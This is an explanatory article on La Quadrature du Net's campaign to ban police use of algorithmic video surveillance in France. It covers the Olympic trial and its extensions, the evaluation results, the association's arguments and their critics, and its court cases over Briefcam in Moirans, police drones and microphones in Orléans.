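# La Quadrature du Net's strategy for banning algorithmic surveillance

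## The association, the technology and the French law

La Quadrature du Net is a French association that defends civil liberties against digital surveillance and censorship. Much of its work now concerns algorithmic video surveillance (AVS, or VSA in French), software that analyses live or recorded camera footage to detect, classify or follow people, objects and events. French towns have bought such software for years, often without telling residents, and since 2023 a temporary law has let the authorities test one form of it. La Quadrature du Net wants Parliament to prohibit police use of the technology rather than regulate it better.

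### From the internet to the street

Free-software activists founded La Quadrature du Net in 2008. The name, "squaring the net", plays on the impossible task of squaring the circle. The founders held that no state could control the flow of information online without harming public freedoms. They first campaigned against the HADOPI law, which set escalating penalties for people who shared copyrighted files, and ACTA, an international agreement against counterfeiting. They also defended net neutrality, the principle that operators should treat all internet traffic alike. The loose collective became a registered association in 2013. It has continued this earlier work, and its case against HADOPI was still open in 2025.

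La Quadrature du Net turned to street surveillance in September 2019, when it and dozens of other organisations launched Technopolice, a campaign against technology-driven policing. The campaign's manifesto begins with a survey of local projects. Police in Toulouse, Valenciennes, Strasbourg and Paris were testing automated video analysis. In Saint-Étienne, a start-up and the municipality planned microphones that would alert officers to suspicious noise. In Marseille and Nice, contractors such as Thales and Engie were promoting "Safe City" packages, with advertised uses ranging from emotion recognition to linking databases for predictive policing. The signatories saw these projects as part of a single development that would entrench discrimination and muzzle social movements, and they called for resistance to it. Much of this was forecast, since many of the projects were still trials or sales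 proposals. The campaign therefore set out to document what towns were actually buying.

La Quadrature du Net is a small association, with 18 members and 9 employees at the end of 2025, according to its annual report, *Bilan moral et d’activités 2025*. Donations bring in between €230,000 and €260,000 a year and have stopped growing. A long-standing funder, the Open Society Foundations, has withdrawn. The association ended the year with a deficit of €49,747.64. It let a fixed-term post on ecology lapse, and the employee who researched and campaigned on surveillance and AI left.

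A lack of money limits what La Quadrature du Net can campaign against. In early 2025, two surveillance bills went through Parliament at the same time, one on drug trafficking and one on transport security. The association had the resources to campaign against only one and chose the drug trafficking bill. It could do little more than publish its analysis of the transport bill, which extended the AVS trial.

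### How the software works

AVS adds software to cameras that towns already own, and its main selling point is that it can monitor footage that towns lack the staff to watch. La Quadrature du Net's report *Algorithmic Video Surveillance* puts the number of cameras on French public roads at nearly 100,000 and notes that nobody watches most of what they film. Nice alone has 4,500, and its then mayor, Christian Estrosi, conceded that the city did not have 4,500 people to watch them.

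A computer processes an image as a grid of coloured pixels. Developers train the software on examples until it can link patterns of pixels to labels such as "car", "suitcase" or "person in a red shirt and blue trousers". A product chains several algorithms together. One isolates the elements in a picture, another labels them, and a third follows each element from frame to frame. Others apply simple rules, such as checking whether someone has crossed a line drawn on the image. The vendor chooses the combination, often to suit the police or the town hall, and publishes neither the code nor the training data.

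In live use, the software scans incoming video for predefined situations, such as a bag left on a platform or a person lying down. When it finds a match, it alerts the control room, where an operator looks at the screen and decides whether to send officers.

An investigator can use the software to search recordings, for example for every man in a yellow T-shirt and black trousers who passed through a district in the past 24 hours. The software can also condense hours of video into a few minutes by cutting the parts where nothing relevant happens.

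La Quadrature du Net sees no technical reason to separate live detection from the use of AVS on recordings, because the same analysis underlies both, but French law treats them differently. The temporary law of 2023 covers only live detection. According to a report to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, investigators may run analysis software on recordings in a criminal inquiry, in response to a judicial request, and the data protection authority, the CNIL, checks that they follow the rules. The association rejects that reading and considers the investigative use of AVS illegal too.

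Facial recognition software measures the distances between chosen points on a face and turns them into a numerical template. To identify someone in a photograph, French police use the software to compare that person's template with those in the TAJ, a criminal records file. A 2012 decree authorised the use of facial recognition on this file, which by La Quadrature du Net's count includes photographs of 8 million people.

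Re-identification software traces a person's route through a city without needing their name or face. It compares images from two cameras, or from one camera at different times, using a "signature" built from clothing, build, height, skin colour and accessories. This signature may stop working if the person changes coats, whereas a face print stays useful for years. But an officer who stops the person anywhere along the route can link their name to the whole route.

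La Quadrature du Net's example is Prevent PCP, a European project in Paris and Marseille that its promoters present as luggage tracking. Since two suitcases can look identical, the software also relies on the appearance of the person carrying them. The technique's legal status depends on whether it processes "biometric" data, meaning physical or behavioural data that can uniquely identify someone. European data protection law gives such data special protection. The association argues that picking one person out of a crowd by build and clothing is biometric identification. Promoters of AVS deny that their systems process biometric data.

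### The trial of 2023 and its first extension

Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics, the "Olympic law", gave live AVS its first legal basis. It let the authorities trial detection software on images from fixed cameras and drones at sporting, recreational and cultural events exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. It also forbade facial recognition and any other biometric identification. The Conseil constitutionnel (Constitutional Council), which can review laws before they take effect, examined the trial at the request of opposition deputies and upheld it.

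Parliament left the choice of what to detect to the government. A decree of 28 August 2023 lists eight kinds of event:

- abandoned objects;
- the presence or use of weapons;
- a person or vehicle going against the normal direction of traffic;
- a person or vehicle entering, or staying in, a forbidden or sensitive area;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- crowd movements;
- excessive crowd density;
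- outbreaks of fire.

The list is narrower than what vendors offer. Evitech's product Jaguar also flags frequent stops, groups, and people who move too fast or too slowly. None of the eight categories requires the software to identify anyone, which matters to defenders of the trial.

Prefects, the state's local representatives, authorised the trial for Taylor Swift concerts and Paris Saint-Germain football matches as well as the Games. It was due to end in March 2025. In late 2024 an evaluation committee gave the government a report that cast doubt on how well the software worked. The government nevertheless used the transport security bill to seek an extension to 2027, and Parliament agreed.

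The Constitutional Council struck the extension down on procedural grounds on 24 April 2025. Article 45 of the French Constitution requires an amendment at first reading to have at least an indirect link with the original bill, and the Council found none here, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) recalled in a later submission to the same court. The judges did not rule that AVS was incompatible with fundamental rights, so the government could try again with a more suitable bill. Meanwhile, the planned end date had passed, and live AVS had lost its legal basis.

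Within months, a more suitable bill arrived, to prepare the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps. In the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, one speaker treated the disappointing evaluation as a reason to continue the trial, blaming the problems of 2024 on haste, which had affected the choice of products and their settings. The speaker acknowledged that the dates in the bill did not extend to the 2030 Games. The bill was still before Parliament in early 2026; once passed, it renewed the trial until 2027.

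### The RIPOST law of 2026

That deadline did not last the year. Article 19 of a wider public-order bill, already under discussion, proposed to extend and broaden the trial. The bill's full title, which begins *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (Sénat, 2026), promises immediate responses to disturbances of public order, security and tranquillity, and its French initials gave the law its nickname, RIPOST. The Senate passed the bill on 26 May 2026 and sent it to the National Assembly, where it became bill 2850.

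In June the Assembly's law committee deleted Article 19. The government tabled a new version on 2 July, and the deputies adopted it (Assemblée nationale, *Amendement n°907*, 2026). The government argued that the permitted purposes would stay the same and that more varied and frequent use would produce better evidence for the final evaluation. It gave an international summit and a tourist site as examples of what the trial could now cover, and traced the idea to a Senate review of the Olympic law.

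Article 19 remained in the final text of 21 July 2026, which the Sénat has published. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported that the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August. The AVS provision remained and, after renumbering, is Article 50 of the law now in force.

The provision extends the trial to 31 December 2030. The 2023 law allowed the software only for events, while the new one also allows it in buildings and places open to the public that face a particular risk, whether permanently or in exceptional circumstances. The interior minister is to list these places by order. In September 2026, La Quadrature du Net noted in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that the list was still unknown and could affect any town in France.

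According to the same article, three-month authorisations, renewable without limit, could make the surveillance almost permanent. The official text applies the three-month limit only to places under exceptional risk. Where the risk is permanent, the authorisation lasts as long as the permit for the cameras. Authorisations for events still last one month at a time and are also renewable. The amendments leave the ban on facial recognition in place.

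La Quadrature du Net describes this sequence as a strategy of small steps. The end date of the "experimental" measure has moved from 2025 to 2027 and then to 2030, which fits that description but does not show that anyone planned the extensions from the start. Not every proposal has passed. The joint committee of the two houses, which settled the final wording, rejected an amendment by the deputy Paul Midy to legalise AVS against theft in shops. The Assemblée nationale has passed a separate bill on the subject at first reading, but it had not become law by September 2026.

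A more ambitious bill, which would generalise AVS, has made less progress. It reached the Senate on 12 May 2026, while the Senate was considering RIPOST, and was referred to the law committee the same day. The Assemblée nationale's file on the *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026) lists no later step. In September, live AVS was still only experimental.

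### Facial recognition and the protests of autumn 2026

In October 2026 a movement started by secondary-school pupils merged with protests over the cost of living. Violence and looting broke out on the margins of the 17 October demonstrations. Two days later the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, defended the government's response before deputies, including longer police custody for some suspects, according to LCP's *Les violences du 17 octobre s'invitent dans une audition de Gérald Darmanin* (2026). La Quadrature du Net's *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026) says the minister also announced that facial recognition would be used to identify people who had taken part in the movement.

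The RIPOST law does not authorise this, since it covers the detection of events, but the police can use the criminal records file instead. La Quadrature du Net's *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026) cites a figure from the investigative outlet Disclose of up to 1 million such searches in 2024, and points out that the file can include people who were taken to a police station but never prosecuted. The association considers the legal basis, a 2012 decree, very weak. If the decree is sufficient, though, the minister did not need Parliament to pass a new law.

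Officers can also run a search in the street. La Brèche's *Les forces de l’ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026), an interview with the Disclose journalist Ariane Lavrilleux, describes a facial recognition tool on the work phones of all police officers and gendarmes. It opens with an identity check in Marseille in April 2025. Officers photographed Ahmed, an 18-year-old apprentice pastry cook, and learned from the picture that he was in France legally, without his having to show his papers.

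## Why it demands a ban and rejects regulation

La Quadrature du Net doubts that any legal limit on police use of AVS would hold. It also objects to the surveillance itself, even when the software works well and officers obey the rules. Evidence about vendors, police and regulators can settle much of the argument over whether limits would hold, but it bears less directly on the second objection, which is mainly a judgement about what public space is for.

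### What the ban would cover

In its 2024 booklet on algorithmic video surveillance, La Quadrature du Net asks for a complete ban on using algorithms "to analyze human activities for police purposes". The ban would cover live alerts and searches of recordings, but not the cameras themselves or software with no police purpose, such as software that counts passing cars for a city.

The demand goes further on facial recognition. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net wrote that it did not want the technology's legal framework or design improved. It also opposed technical and commercial development and demanded an outright ban ("interdiction pure et simple"). The text first appeared in its guide to identity checks, *Reconnaissance faciale et contrôle d’identité* (2026), which dismisses phone unlocking and airport gates as unnecessary uses that accustom people to scanning their own faces. The guide's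 introduction calls more narrowly for a total ban on use in France. The difference matters because French companies such as Idemia and Thales sell the technology to foreign police forces.

The guide compares facial recognition to cloning and plutonium, which it describes as so dangerous that states regulate or ban them. The comparison supports strict regulation at least as well as a ban, since states license the handling of plutonium.

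### Whether limits can hold

La Quadrature du Net argues that no technical boundary can separate acceptable AVS from unacceptable AVS, because the same algorithms detect an object in the middle of the road and a person asleep on the street. The Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of the Olympic trial, gives this some support. Software set to find abandoned objects sometimes flagged people who were sitting or standing still, homeless people in particular.

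Yet the evaluation also shows that a product can have limits. The software missed abandoned bags because it could not identify individuals, and so could not tell a bag's owner from a stranger who stopped beside it. Re-identification might correct this fault, which gives vendors and users a reason to ask for it. Jusquiame (2026), in *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique*, an investigation of software tested in Toulouse, quotes an assurance that the technology is ready to find a person live from a photograph if the law allows it. The limit on identification depends on law, contracts and settings, so the technical argument for a ban is only as strong as the case that nobody can enforce them.

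La Quadrature's case for a ban rests partly on secrecy. A town that wants to catch people dumping rubbish may buy a package with many other functions, and outsiders cannot tell which ones officers use. Marseille's contract had an optional second stage containing the most contentious functions, and the association could not find out whether the city ever installed it. Briefcam, which as many as 200 French towns reportedly use, includes facial recognition as an option. The association says that this option is on by default, and that sales staff explain how to switch it off if the CNIL arrives unannounced. During the debates on the Olympic law, the government refused a right to transparency about the algorithms, citing security.

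During the Games, the Paris police did not tell even the official evaluators, the Comité d'évaluation, about some test sites in time, including the Château de Versailles. In another case, a software alert led SNCF, the national railway company, to report a person for being in a closed tunnel. The official record named the operator who watched the screen but left out the software, on the grounds that a human had made the finding. Anyone defending themselves against such a report would not learn that an algorithm had started the case. A law could fix this by requiring every case file to mention the software, so secrecy justifies a ban only if the police would ignore such rules.

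La Quadrature du Net says that towns installed algorithmic video surveillance for years without a legal basis, and that neither impact assessments nor local ethics committees stopped them. The Briefcam affair partly supports this, since the data protection regulator, the CNIL, did act, but long after the police had started using the software. In December 2024 it gave the interior ministry and six municipalities formal notice to correct failings in their use of Briefcam. The ministry had recognised only in 2023 that the rules on investigative software applied, and it sent some of the required compliance commitments years late.

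Facial recognition on police phones is a stronger example. According to a deputy's question published by the Assemblée nationale, only specially authorised officers may search the criminal records file by face, and only in a judicial investigation under judicial supervision. That rules out using it for identity checks in the street. Several officers nevertheless said they had received no recent instruction to stop doing so.

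Officers who ignore restrictions can also ignore a ban. The association concedes in its guide that calling a practice illegal will not stop the police while nobody checks for abuses or punishes them. But a ban would be easier to check, because finding the software installed would be enough to establish a breach. Under regulation, an inspector must work out what officers did with it.

The association also expects each permission to lead to another. In a note to members of Parliament, La Quadrature du Net (2023) said that legalising one use at a time was a dead end. It later pointed to a June 2023 Senate vote for a three-year trial of facial recognition. The government replied that it was too soon. The national human rights commission, the CNCDH (2024), likewise described the Olympic trial as a new stage in a surveillance apparatus that began with a 1995 law.

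The later extensions of the trial fit this prediction, but the ban on facial recognition in live AVS has survived them all. The association replies that vendors present facial recognition as the red line so that everything else looks mild. But if both keeping and lifting the ban count as evidence of the strategy, this part of the argument cannot be tested.

### The objection to surveillance that works

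La Quadrature du Net's main objection is to whom the software picks out, so making it more accurate would not resolve the problem. Products on the market detect people who stay too long in one place, lie down or gather outside a building. The association argues that these settings target beggars, homeless people, sex workers and young people from working-class neighbourhoods who have nowhere else to meet. Better detection of people lying on the pavement, for example, would flag more of them. In the association's view, the software is built on the idea that streets are for passing through on the way to work or the shops.

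Algorithmic video surveillance (AVS) also reduces the staff needed to follow people. Following a political opponent once took many officers, which forced the police to choose their targets. With AVS, one officer can follow a person across a city's cameras with almost no effort. La Quadrature du Net estimates that 250,000 police officers and gendarmes using the software could match the capabilities of millions without it. The shortage of staff was an unwritten safeguard for anonymity, which the association holds people need in order to protest and move about freely.

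La Quadrature du Net also uses history to argue against facial recognition. In 1883 Alphonse Bertillon, who worked for the Paris police, proposed identifying people by detailed measurements of their bodies. From 1912 the state made people without a fixed home carry a booklet of such measurements. The wartime Vichy regime used existing filing methods to find Jews, communists and members of the Resistance. La Quadrature du Net concludes that governments inherit the tools of their predecessors, and cites the American immigration agency ICE's use of facial recognition as a current example.

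This argument is hard to refute because it rests on a forecast about future governments. For the same reason, it is hard to limit to algorithmic surveillance, since tax records and identity cards are open to similar abuse. It also applies less well to the Olympic trial than to facial recognition. The association itself describes most of the eight permitted detections as not very sensitive for civil liberties, and an alert about a dangerous crowd protects the people in it. The association answers that the software must analyse everyone continuously to find those events.

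### The case for regulated use

Defenders of AVS point to the shortage of people to watch the screens. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators, according to the Comité d’évaluation. They argue that AVS is a useful aid that leaves every decision to a human, and that a ban would give it up because of what other products or governments might do.

The CNIL has taken the risks seriously but has not asked for a ban. In a July 2022 position quoted by the Sénat, it said that algorithms for detecting suspicious behaviour brought a change of degree. According to an Assemblée nationale document on AVS in shops, it concluded that such processing needed a specific law strictly limiting its use.

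The Senate's rapporteurs add that the Olympic law gave a framework to practices whose legality had been uncertain. This is a serious reply to the argument about ignored safeguards, because much of the abuse La Quadrature cites took place before Parliament had set any specific rules. The association answers that the law did not end the illegal uses, saying that SNCF and RATP, the Paris transport operator, ran the Prevent PCP luggage project without a legal basis while taking part in the official trial.

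Evaluation is meant to keep the decision open. One speaker in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale supported the trial because of its strict framework, and said that Parliament should end it by either passing a new law in light of the results or giving up the technology if it had not proved useful. Deputies used the same model for a bill on shops. The committee rewrote that bill as a trial with added guarantees, according to its report, and an amendment on the Assemblée nationale website provides for an evaluation with independent members and a public report.

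The association trusts human review least. It cites automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and warns that an alert gives an officer an excuse to intervene. Preparation for this risk varied in the Olympic trial. SNCF added a two-hour ethics module to its operators' training. The Paris police gave no specific training on civil liberties, saying every officer's basic training covered them.

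### What the Olympic trial found

The evaluation committee brought together the services that used the software and independent members, among them parliamentarians and specialists in data protection, technology and civil liberties. It visited control rooms and heard vendors, operators and critics, including La Quadrature du Net. Of the four users, the Paris police, SNCF and RATP used software from Wintics, and the city of Cannes used a product from Videtics. The committee had about nine months, much of which was spent adjusting the systems.

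The results varied widely by type of event. In the table, "useful" means that the operator judged an alert relevant to its work.

| Event | Committee's assessment | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden area | Generally satisfactory | RATP, Olympics: 1,222 correct alerts, 324 false, 11 useful |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Generally satisfactory | Paris police, Paralympics: 21 alerts, none false |
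| Crowd density | Generally satisfactory | RATP, Olympics: 305 correct alerts, 41 false, 1 useful |
| Crowd movement | Uncertain | RATP set the speed threshold so high that it received no alerts during the Olympics |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven | RATP, Olympics: 42 correct alerts, 151 false, 2 useful |
| Weapons | Uneven | Only Cannes tested this; outstretched arms set off alerts |
| Fire | Very unsatisfactory | Vehicle lights and illuminated signs set off alerts |
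| Person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory | In Cannes the software classified a pavement as a person |

A correct alert was often useless, for example when the software detected maintenance workers in a closed area. At the Cannes Film Festival, it raised 37,194 alarms. Operators dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. The Paris police did better at the Paralympics, where 55 alerts led the control room to act. The committee called the operational value limited but real. It also concluded that the system, as tested, did not harm public freedoms in its design or use. It left politicians to choose between ending and extending the trial.

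These figures measure false alarms much better than missed events. To count missed events, someone has to watch the same footage without the software, and only some operators did so, occasionally. The committee would have liked staff to test the software by staging abandoned bags and intrusions. The Paris police kept no performance statistics during the Olympics. The Sénat later concluded in a report that the trial had not allowed a real assessment of whether AVS was worthwhile.

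An argument for a ban based on poor performance would fail once the software improved, and it already shows signs of improving. By the Christmas market of December 2024, better-placed cameras and new settings had reduced false alarms in Cannes, though many errors remained. Filankembo (2026), in *La police française utilise une puissante IA pour retrouver facilement les pilleurs*, describes police using Système V to look for looters after the demonstrations of 17 October. The software searches thousands of hours of recorded video from a written prompt. Its speed on recordings is not evidence about live detection, but it makes it look risky to base a campaign on AVS being useless.

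The association still sometimes argues that video surveillance doesn't work. Its booklet calls video surveillance useless and cites a 2020 report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, which found no overall correlation between cameras and crime levels in public places. Elsewhere it warns that AVS will give the police enormous power. Both claims can be true, since a system may fail to reduce crime and still let officers track people, but only the warning about power is a reason to ban software that works.

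### "Ethical" AI and the CNIL

This is also why the association distrusts talk of ethical AI. It argues that when vendors blame errors on "bias", they imply that a neutral algorithm is possible and that engineers can fix the fault. Even with better training data, someone still has to decide which behaviour deserves an alert. The association does cite bias when it helps its case. Its guide says that facial recognition distinguishes some faces better than others and worsens racism. This is consistent as long as bias is one harm among several. But reducing errors would spare some people a wrongful police stop, a benefit the association tends to leave out of its argument.

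La Quadrature du Net also distrusts harmless uses and harmless-sounding names, which it sees as ways to make the public comfortable with the whole product range. XXII, a French company that lost several security contracts, now promotes software that turns traffic lights red for cars when a pedestrian arrives. Vendors speak of detecting "objects" even when these include people, and Orléans described microphones linked to analysis software as an "air vibration detector".

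The association makes a similar charge against the CNIL, which France created in the 1970s as a check on state surveillance. It says that the authority now concentrates on helping businesses and that, by advising on AVS instead of stopping it, the CNIL gives the false impression that the technology is "ethical" and sufficiently safeguarded. This charge is too sweeping, since the Briefcam notice shows that the authority still acts against the state, but it is stronger as a complaint about timing.

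### Its reading of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans a few practices as unacceptable, puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, requires transparency from some others and leaves the rest unregulated. La Quadrature du Net's *With the AI Act adopted, the techno-solutionist gold-rush can continue*, published in May 2024, describes this structure as a means of building a market and making AI socially acceptable.

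Article 5 of the AI Act bans the police from identifying people remotely and in real time by their biometric data in public places. The association objects that the exceptions make the ban ineffective. They cover searches for trafficking victims and missing people, imminent threats to life, terrorist attacks, and suspects in listed serious offences. The ban does not cover searches of recordings. This is accurate but omits the safeguards. The exceptions apply only where national law provides for them, and each use normally needs prior authorisation from a court or independent authority. Article 26 also requires authorisation for searches of recordings, but it exempts the initial identification of a suspect, which is a large gap.

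The association also complains that companies assess their own products. This is broadly true of police systems, although an outside body must check biometric ones if the provider has not fully applied official technical standards. Article 6.3 contains what the association calls a "filter", which exempts a system in a high-risk field from the main duties if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. An AVS vendor could try to claim this exemption by describing an alert as preparation for a human decision. Systems that profile individuals do not qualify, but it is debatable whether a detector of falls or crowds profiles anyone.

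The association notes that the public register of high-risk systems leaves out law enforcement. The police must still register their systems in a section that only the authorities can see, so the exemption blocks public scrutiny but not official supervision. That supervision will start later than planned, because an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

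The association is right that the Act does not prohibit the kind of AVS used for the Olympics. But the Act does not oblige France to allow biometric surveillance either. Article 5 expressly lets member states adopt stricter laws on remote biometric identification, so France could enact much of the ban the association wants.

### The charge that it does not go far enough

Some opponents of technology consider the association too moderate. Pièces et main d'œuvre's pamphlet *Technopolice*, written by Tomjo and Marius Blouin in June 2022, accuses it of fighting the abuses of computing while defending computing itself. Tomjo and Blouin use "technopolice" to mean the technological organisation of the whole city, including automated trains, smart meters and sensors in rubbish bins, with police cameras a minor part. They compare the association to a trade union that suggests improvements to the company,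 and they dismiss laws and ethics committees because they think these make technology acceptable. They prefer the movements against smart meters and 5G, which attacked the infrastructure.

The association answers part of this in its later texts. It now opposes the development of facial recognition as well as its abuse, and in its article on the AI Act it blames AI for adding to the damage done by "over-computerization". But the pamphlet's argument that harmless uses prepare the public for harmful ones also applies to traffic counters, which the association's ban on AVS does not cover. The best reason for stopping at police uses is that the police can detain people and use force, so their mistakes and abuses do more harm.

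The association's legal work creates another tension. It calls existing safeguards bogus, yet it relies on data protection law in its complaints and court cases, and it took Prevent PCP to the CNIL, the authority it accuses of negligence. La Quadrature du Net said it wanted to return the CNIL to its proper role. It can consistently use a weak law while asking for a stronger one, but the arguments available in court can work against a ban. For example, La Quadrature du Net argues that police facial recognition breaches European law because French law lacks clear and precise rules for it. If a court agrees, the government can respond by writing those rules, which would give facial recognition a firmer legal basis, contrary to the association's aim.

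## How it works: documents, courts, local groups and parliament

La Quadrature du Net starts with documents, because residents cannot object to software they have never heard of and a judge needs proof that it exists. A contract or user manual can then support a lawsuit or a local campaign, and both can supply arguments to members of Parliament. Using documents in lawsuits and local campaigns has worked well in a few towns, but the association has had much less success turning local and legal victories into national law.

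### Getting the documents

Anyone in France can ask a public body for contracts, council minutes or technical manuals. If the body refuses, the requester can appeal to the CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents, and then to a court. La Quadrature du Net publishes a guide to these requests and encourages people to share their requests on the website MaDada. The Technopolice campaign has obtained contracts, manuals and maps of camera locations this way. Replies are often slow, redacted or incomplete, but the association still considers this the most effective way to find out what towns have bought.

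La Quadrature du Net runs a secure website where employees of public bodies and surveillance companies can leak documents. It argues that authorities interpret business confidentiality too broadly. In 2025 it gathered testimony and other evidence that police were misusing the national file of passport and identity card data. It sent this to the CNIL to support its 2022 complaint.

Prefects, who authorise drones and live AVS, must publish their orders, but some are almost impossible to find. La Quadrature du Net's *Attrap, a tool to fight the lack of transparency in local surveillance* (2024) gives the example of someone who notices a police drone over Antibes in August 2024 and wants to know who authorised it. The local prefecture spreads its orders over many PDF files and temporarily blocks visitors who open them too quickly. It had published the relevant order as a scanned image, so a text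 search would not find it.

Attrap is a free search engine that visits prefecture websites, downloads the files, converts scanned pages into text and lets users search all of them at once. Automated accounts on the social network Mastodon use it to announce new orders on cameras, drones and AVS. The association used Attrap to prepare a complaint to the CNIL about AVS in Paris, and the Marseille Technopolice group used it to document how often police flew drones there. When it launched in December 2024, it covered only about thirty departments, and mostly orders from that year. It also finds only what prefects have authorised, so it cannot reveal software that a town installed secretly.

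La Quadrature du Net spent several months in 2023 investigating predictive policing software, which forecasts crime, with support from the British organisation Fair Trials. It published its report in January 2024, and an English translation followed in 2025. According to its *2024 Activity Report*, the research covered half a dozen programs that French forces were using or had used. The association found little regulation or evaluation of these programs and concluded that France should ban them. Such research can support a demand for a ban before anyone has a case to bring to court.

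### Moirans, from a trade guide to a court order

Moirans is a small town in the Isère department, in south-eastern France. A resident learned from a guide published by AN2V, a video surveillance association, that the town had Briefcam. In *Briefcam à Moirans (38)*, a post on the Technopolice forum, the resident wrote that this was a great surprise because no council meeting had mentioned automated analysis.

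On 25 July 2020 Bastien Le Querrec, who lives in Moirans, asked the town hall for its documents on video surveillance and the Briefcam software. The town sent some of them, with 52 pages of the technical specifications blacked out. The public contract did not explicitly provide for automated image analysis. But minutes of an August 2018 meeting, held after the town had awarded the contract, showed that the contractor was due to report on the cost of Briefcam. Minutes released later showed that the software had been running since early 2019. According to the forum account, a town can therefore acquire Briefcam through an ordinary contract for cameras.

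In February 2021 the mayor of Moirans still refused to release the user manual, citing trade secrets. The association appealed to the CADA, which found that French law entitled it to the manual. The town refused again, so the association sued. The town handed over the manual before the court ruled.

An English version of a Briefcam manual was already online, thanks to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, but the copy from Moirans was more useful in court because it came from the town itself.

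On 5 August 2021, Le Querrec and the association had filed a separate case against the use of the software. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights association, later joined them, as did a magistrates' union and a lawyers' union. The town replied that there was no decision to challenge because it had never formally adopted one.

The Tribunal administratif de Grenoble (2025), the local administrative court, rejected this argument, inferring a decision from the meeting minutes, the mayor's letters to the CADA and the record of a 2023 CNIL inspection. The town also argued that the deadline for challenging the camera contract had passed in 2018. The court rejected this too, because the vague contract that had helped to hide the software covered only camera control and image masking, and Briefcam did much more.

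### What the Moirans ruling forbids

In its judgment of 24 January 2025, the court annulled the mayor's decision and ordered Moirans to stop using Briefcam immediately. It refused to add the penalty of €1,024 a day that the claimants had requested.

The town had argued that it was not processing personal data, because facial recognition required a separate licence and two of Briefcam's three modules were inactive. The court looked at the remaining module, which could filter people in footage from 38 cameras by sex, height, clothing and movement, and follow someone from one camera to another by appearance. The municipal police used the software mainly against illegal dumping and damage to street furniture, and to read number plates. They also used it on behalf of the gendarmerie.

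The court held that this kind of automated analysis extracts so much more information from footage that it needs specific privacy safeguards. Moirans had none, and had not defined the software's purpose, the data it could process, the area it covered or how long processing could last. It had not informed the public either. The court found breaches of data protection law and of the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights.

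The court's Briefcam order applies only to Moirans. The court found that the town lacked a defined purpose and safeguards, and did not go on to decide whether the software processes biometric data or whether towns need a specific law before they can use it. La Quadrature du Net's *Justice finally finds Briefcam unlawful* nevertheless presents the software itself as illegal, even in judicial investigations, and argues that residents of Saint-Denis, Reims and Brest can now demand that their cities stop using AVS.

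The court also did not settle whether a town may use such software on recordings to answer a request from investigators. Days before the planned hearing, the CNIL told the court that a town could. In *Observations à la suite du mémoire de la CNIL*, the association's lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2025), replied that a town may only hand over its footage, because searching it for suspects is investigative work that towns have no power to do. Moirans had to stop using Briefcam in any case. Another town could define a purpose, adopt safeguards and try to defend its use of the software, but it might still lose on the points the court left open.

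The cameras themselves remain. The association challenged them in a third case, filed in February 2021. The court rejected the case in late 2024, and the association appealed.

### The drone cases and the limits of litigation

A court can stop a surveillance practice because no law allows it, as happened in the association's challenge to police drones. In March 2020 the Paris police began using drones to enforce the Covid lockdown. La Quadrature du Net and the LDH went to court, and on 18 May the Conseil d'État (2020), France's highest administrative court, ruled in their favour. Fixed cameras must be set to keep building entrances and homes out of view. Drones inevitably film such places, according to LDH's *Drones* (2020), and the police had no specific legal framework for the images.

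The association called this a major victory but acknowledged at once, in *First victory against French police drones* (2020), that the government could still authorise the drones by ministerial decree after review by the CNIL. The Paris police went on using drones, this time to watch demonstrations, and the association sued again. On 22 December the Conseil d'État (2020) ordered the police to stop. Parliament was already discussing a security bill that covered police drones (BBC, *France bans use of drones to police protests in Paris*).

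A law of 24 January 2022 supplied the missing legal basis, and a decree of 19 April 2023 set out how to apply it. As the Conseil d'État (2024) explained in a later ruling, the law covers far more than a lockdown. Police and gendarmes may use drones to watch:

- places at particular risk of assault, theft or trafficking;
- gatherings that could cause serious disorder;
- possible terrorist targets;
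- traffic, where public order or safety requires it;
- borders.

They may also use drones in rescues. The law requires each use to be strictly necessary and forbids permanent use. The drones may not record sound or carry facial recognition software, and the Constitutional Council added that the law does not let the police run the images through facial recognition on other systems.

La Quadrature du Net challenged the decree in May 2023. That month, an urgent-applications judge in a related case refused to suspend it, finding no serious doubt about its legality (Conseil d'État, *Emploi de drones à des fins de maintien de l'ordre*, 2023). On 30 December 2024, the court dismissed the association's own challenge.

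Opponents can now contest individual authorisations, but they have to find each one and act quickly. The sponsors of a bill in the Assemblée nationale complained that this leaves civil society to take prefects to court repeatedly. These challenges sometimes succeed. Tribunal administratif de Bordeaux's *Surveillance par drones* (2025) announced the suspension of an order that allowed drones over several towns during a political party's three-day meeting. Attrap helps because an order may expire before anyone finds it by hand.

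The drone cases ended poorly for La Quadrature du Net, which wants a ban. The lawsuits delayed the drones, but the police ended up with broad powers that are harder to challenge. An organisation that wanted better regulation would see the cases as a success, since the police had no specific rules before and now have several strict ones. The lawsuits may not have caused the new powers, because a government that wanted drones could have asked Parliament for them anyway.

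### Three other cases

The association won on broader grounds in Orléans. In April 2021 the city agreed to let the company Sensivic test microphones that analysed street sounds and worked with the city's cameras. The association asked the Tribunal administratif d'Orléans (2024) to annul the agreement, stop the listening and have the data erased. In September 2023 the CNIL said that combining the microphones with cameras in this way was illegal. On 12 July 2024 the court annulled the agreement because no law authorised the system, and the judgment is now final. A city that wants such microphones therefore needs Parliament to pass a law first, whereas better local rules might have been enough to save the project in Moirans.

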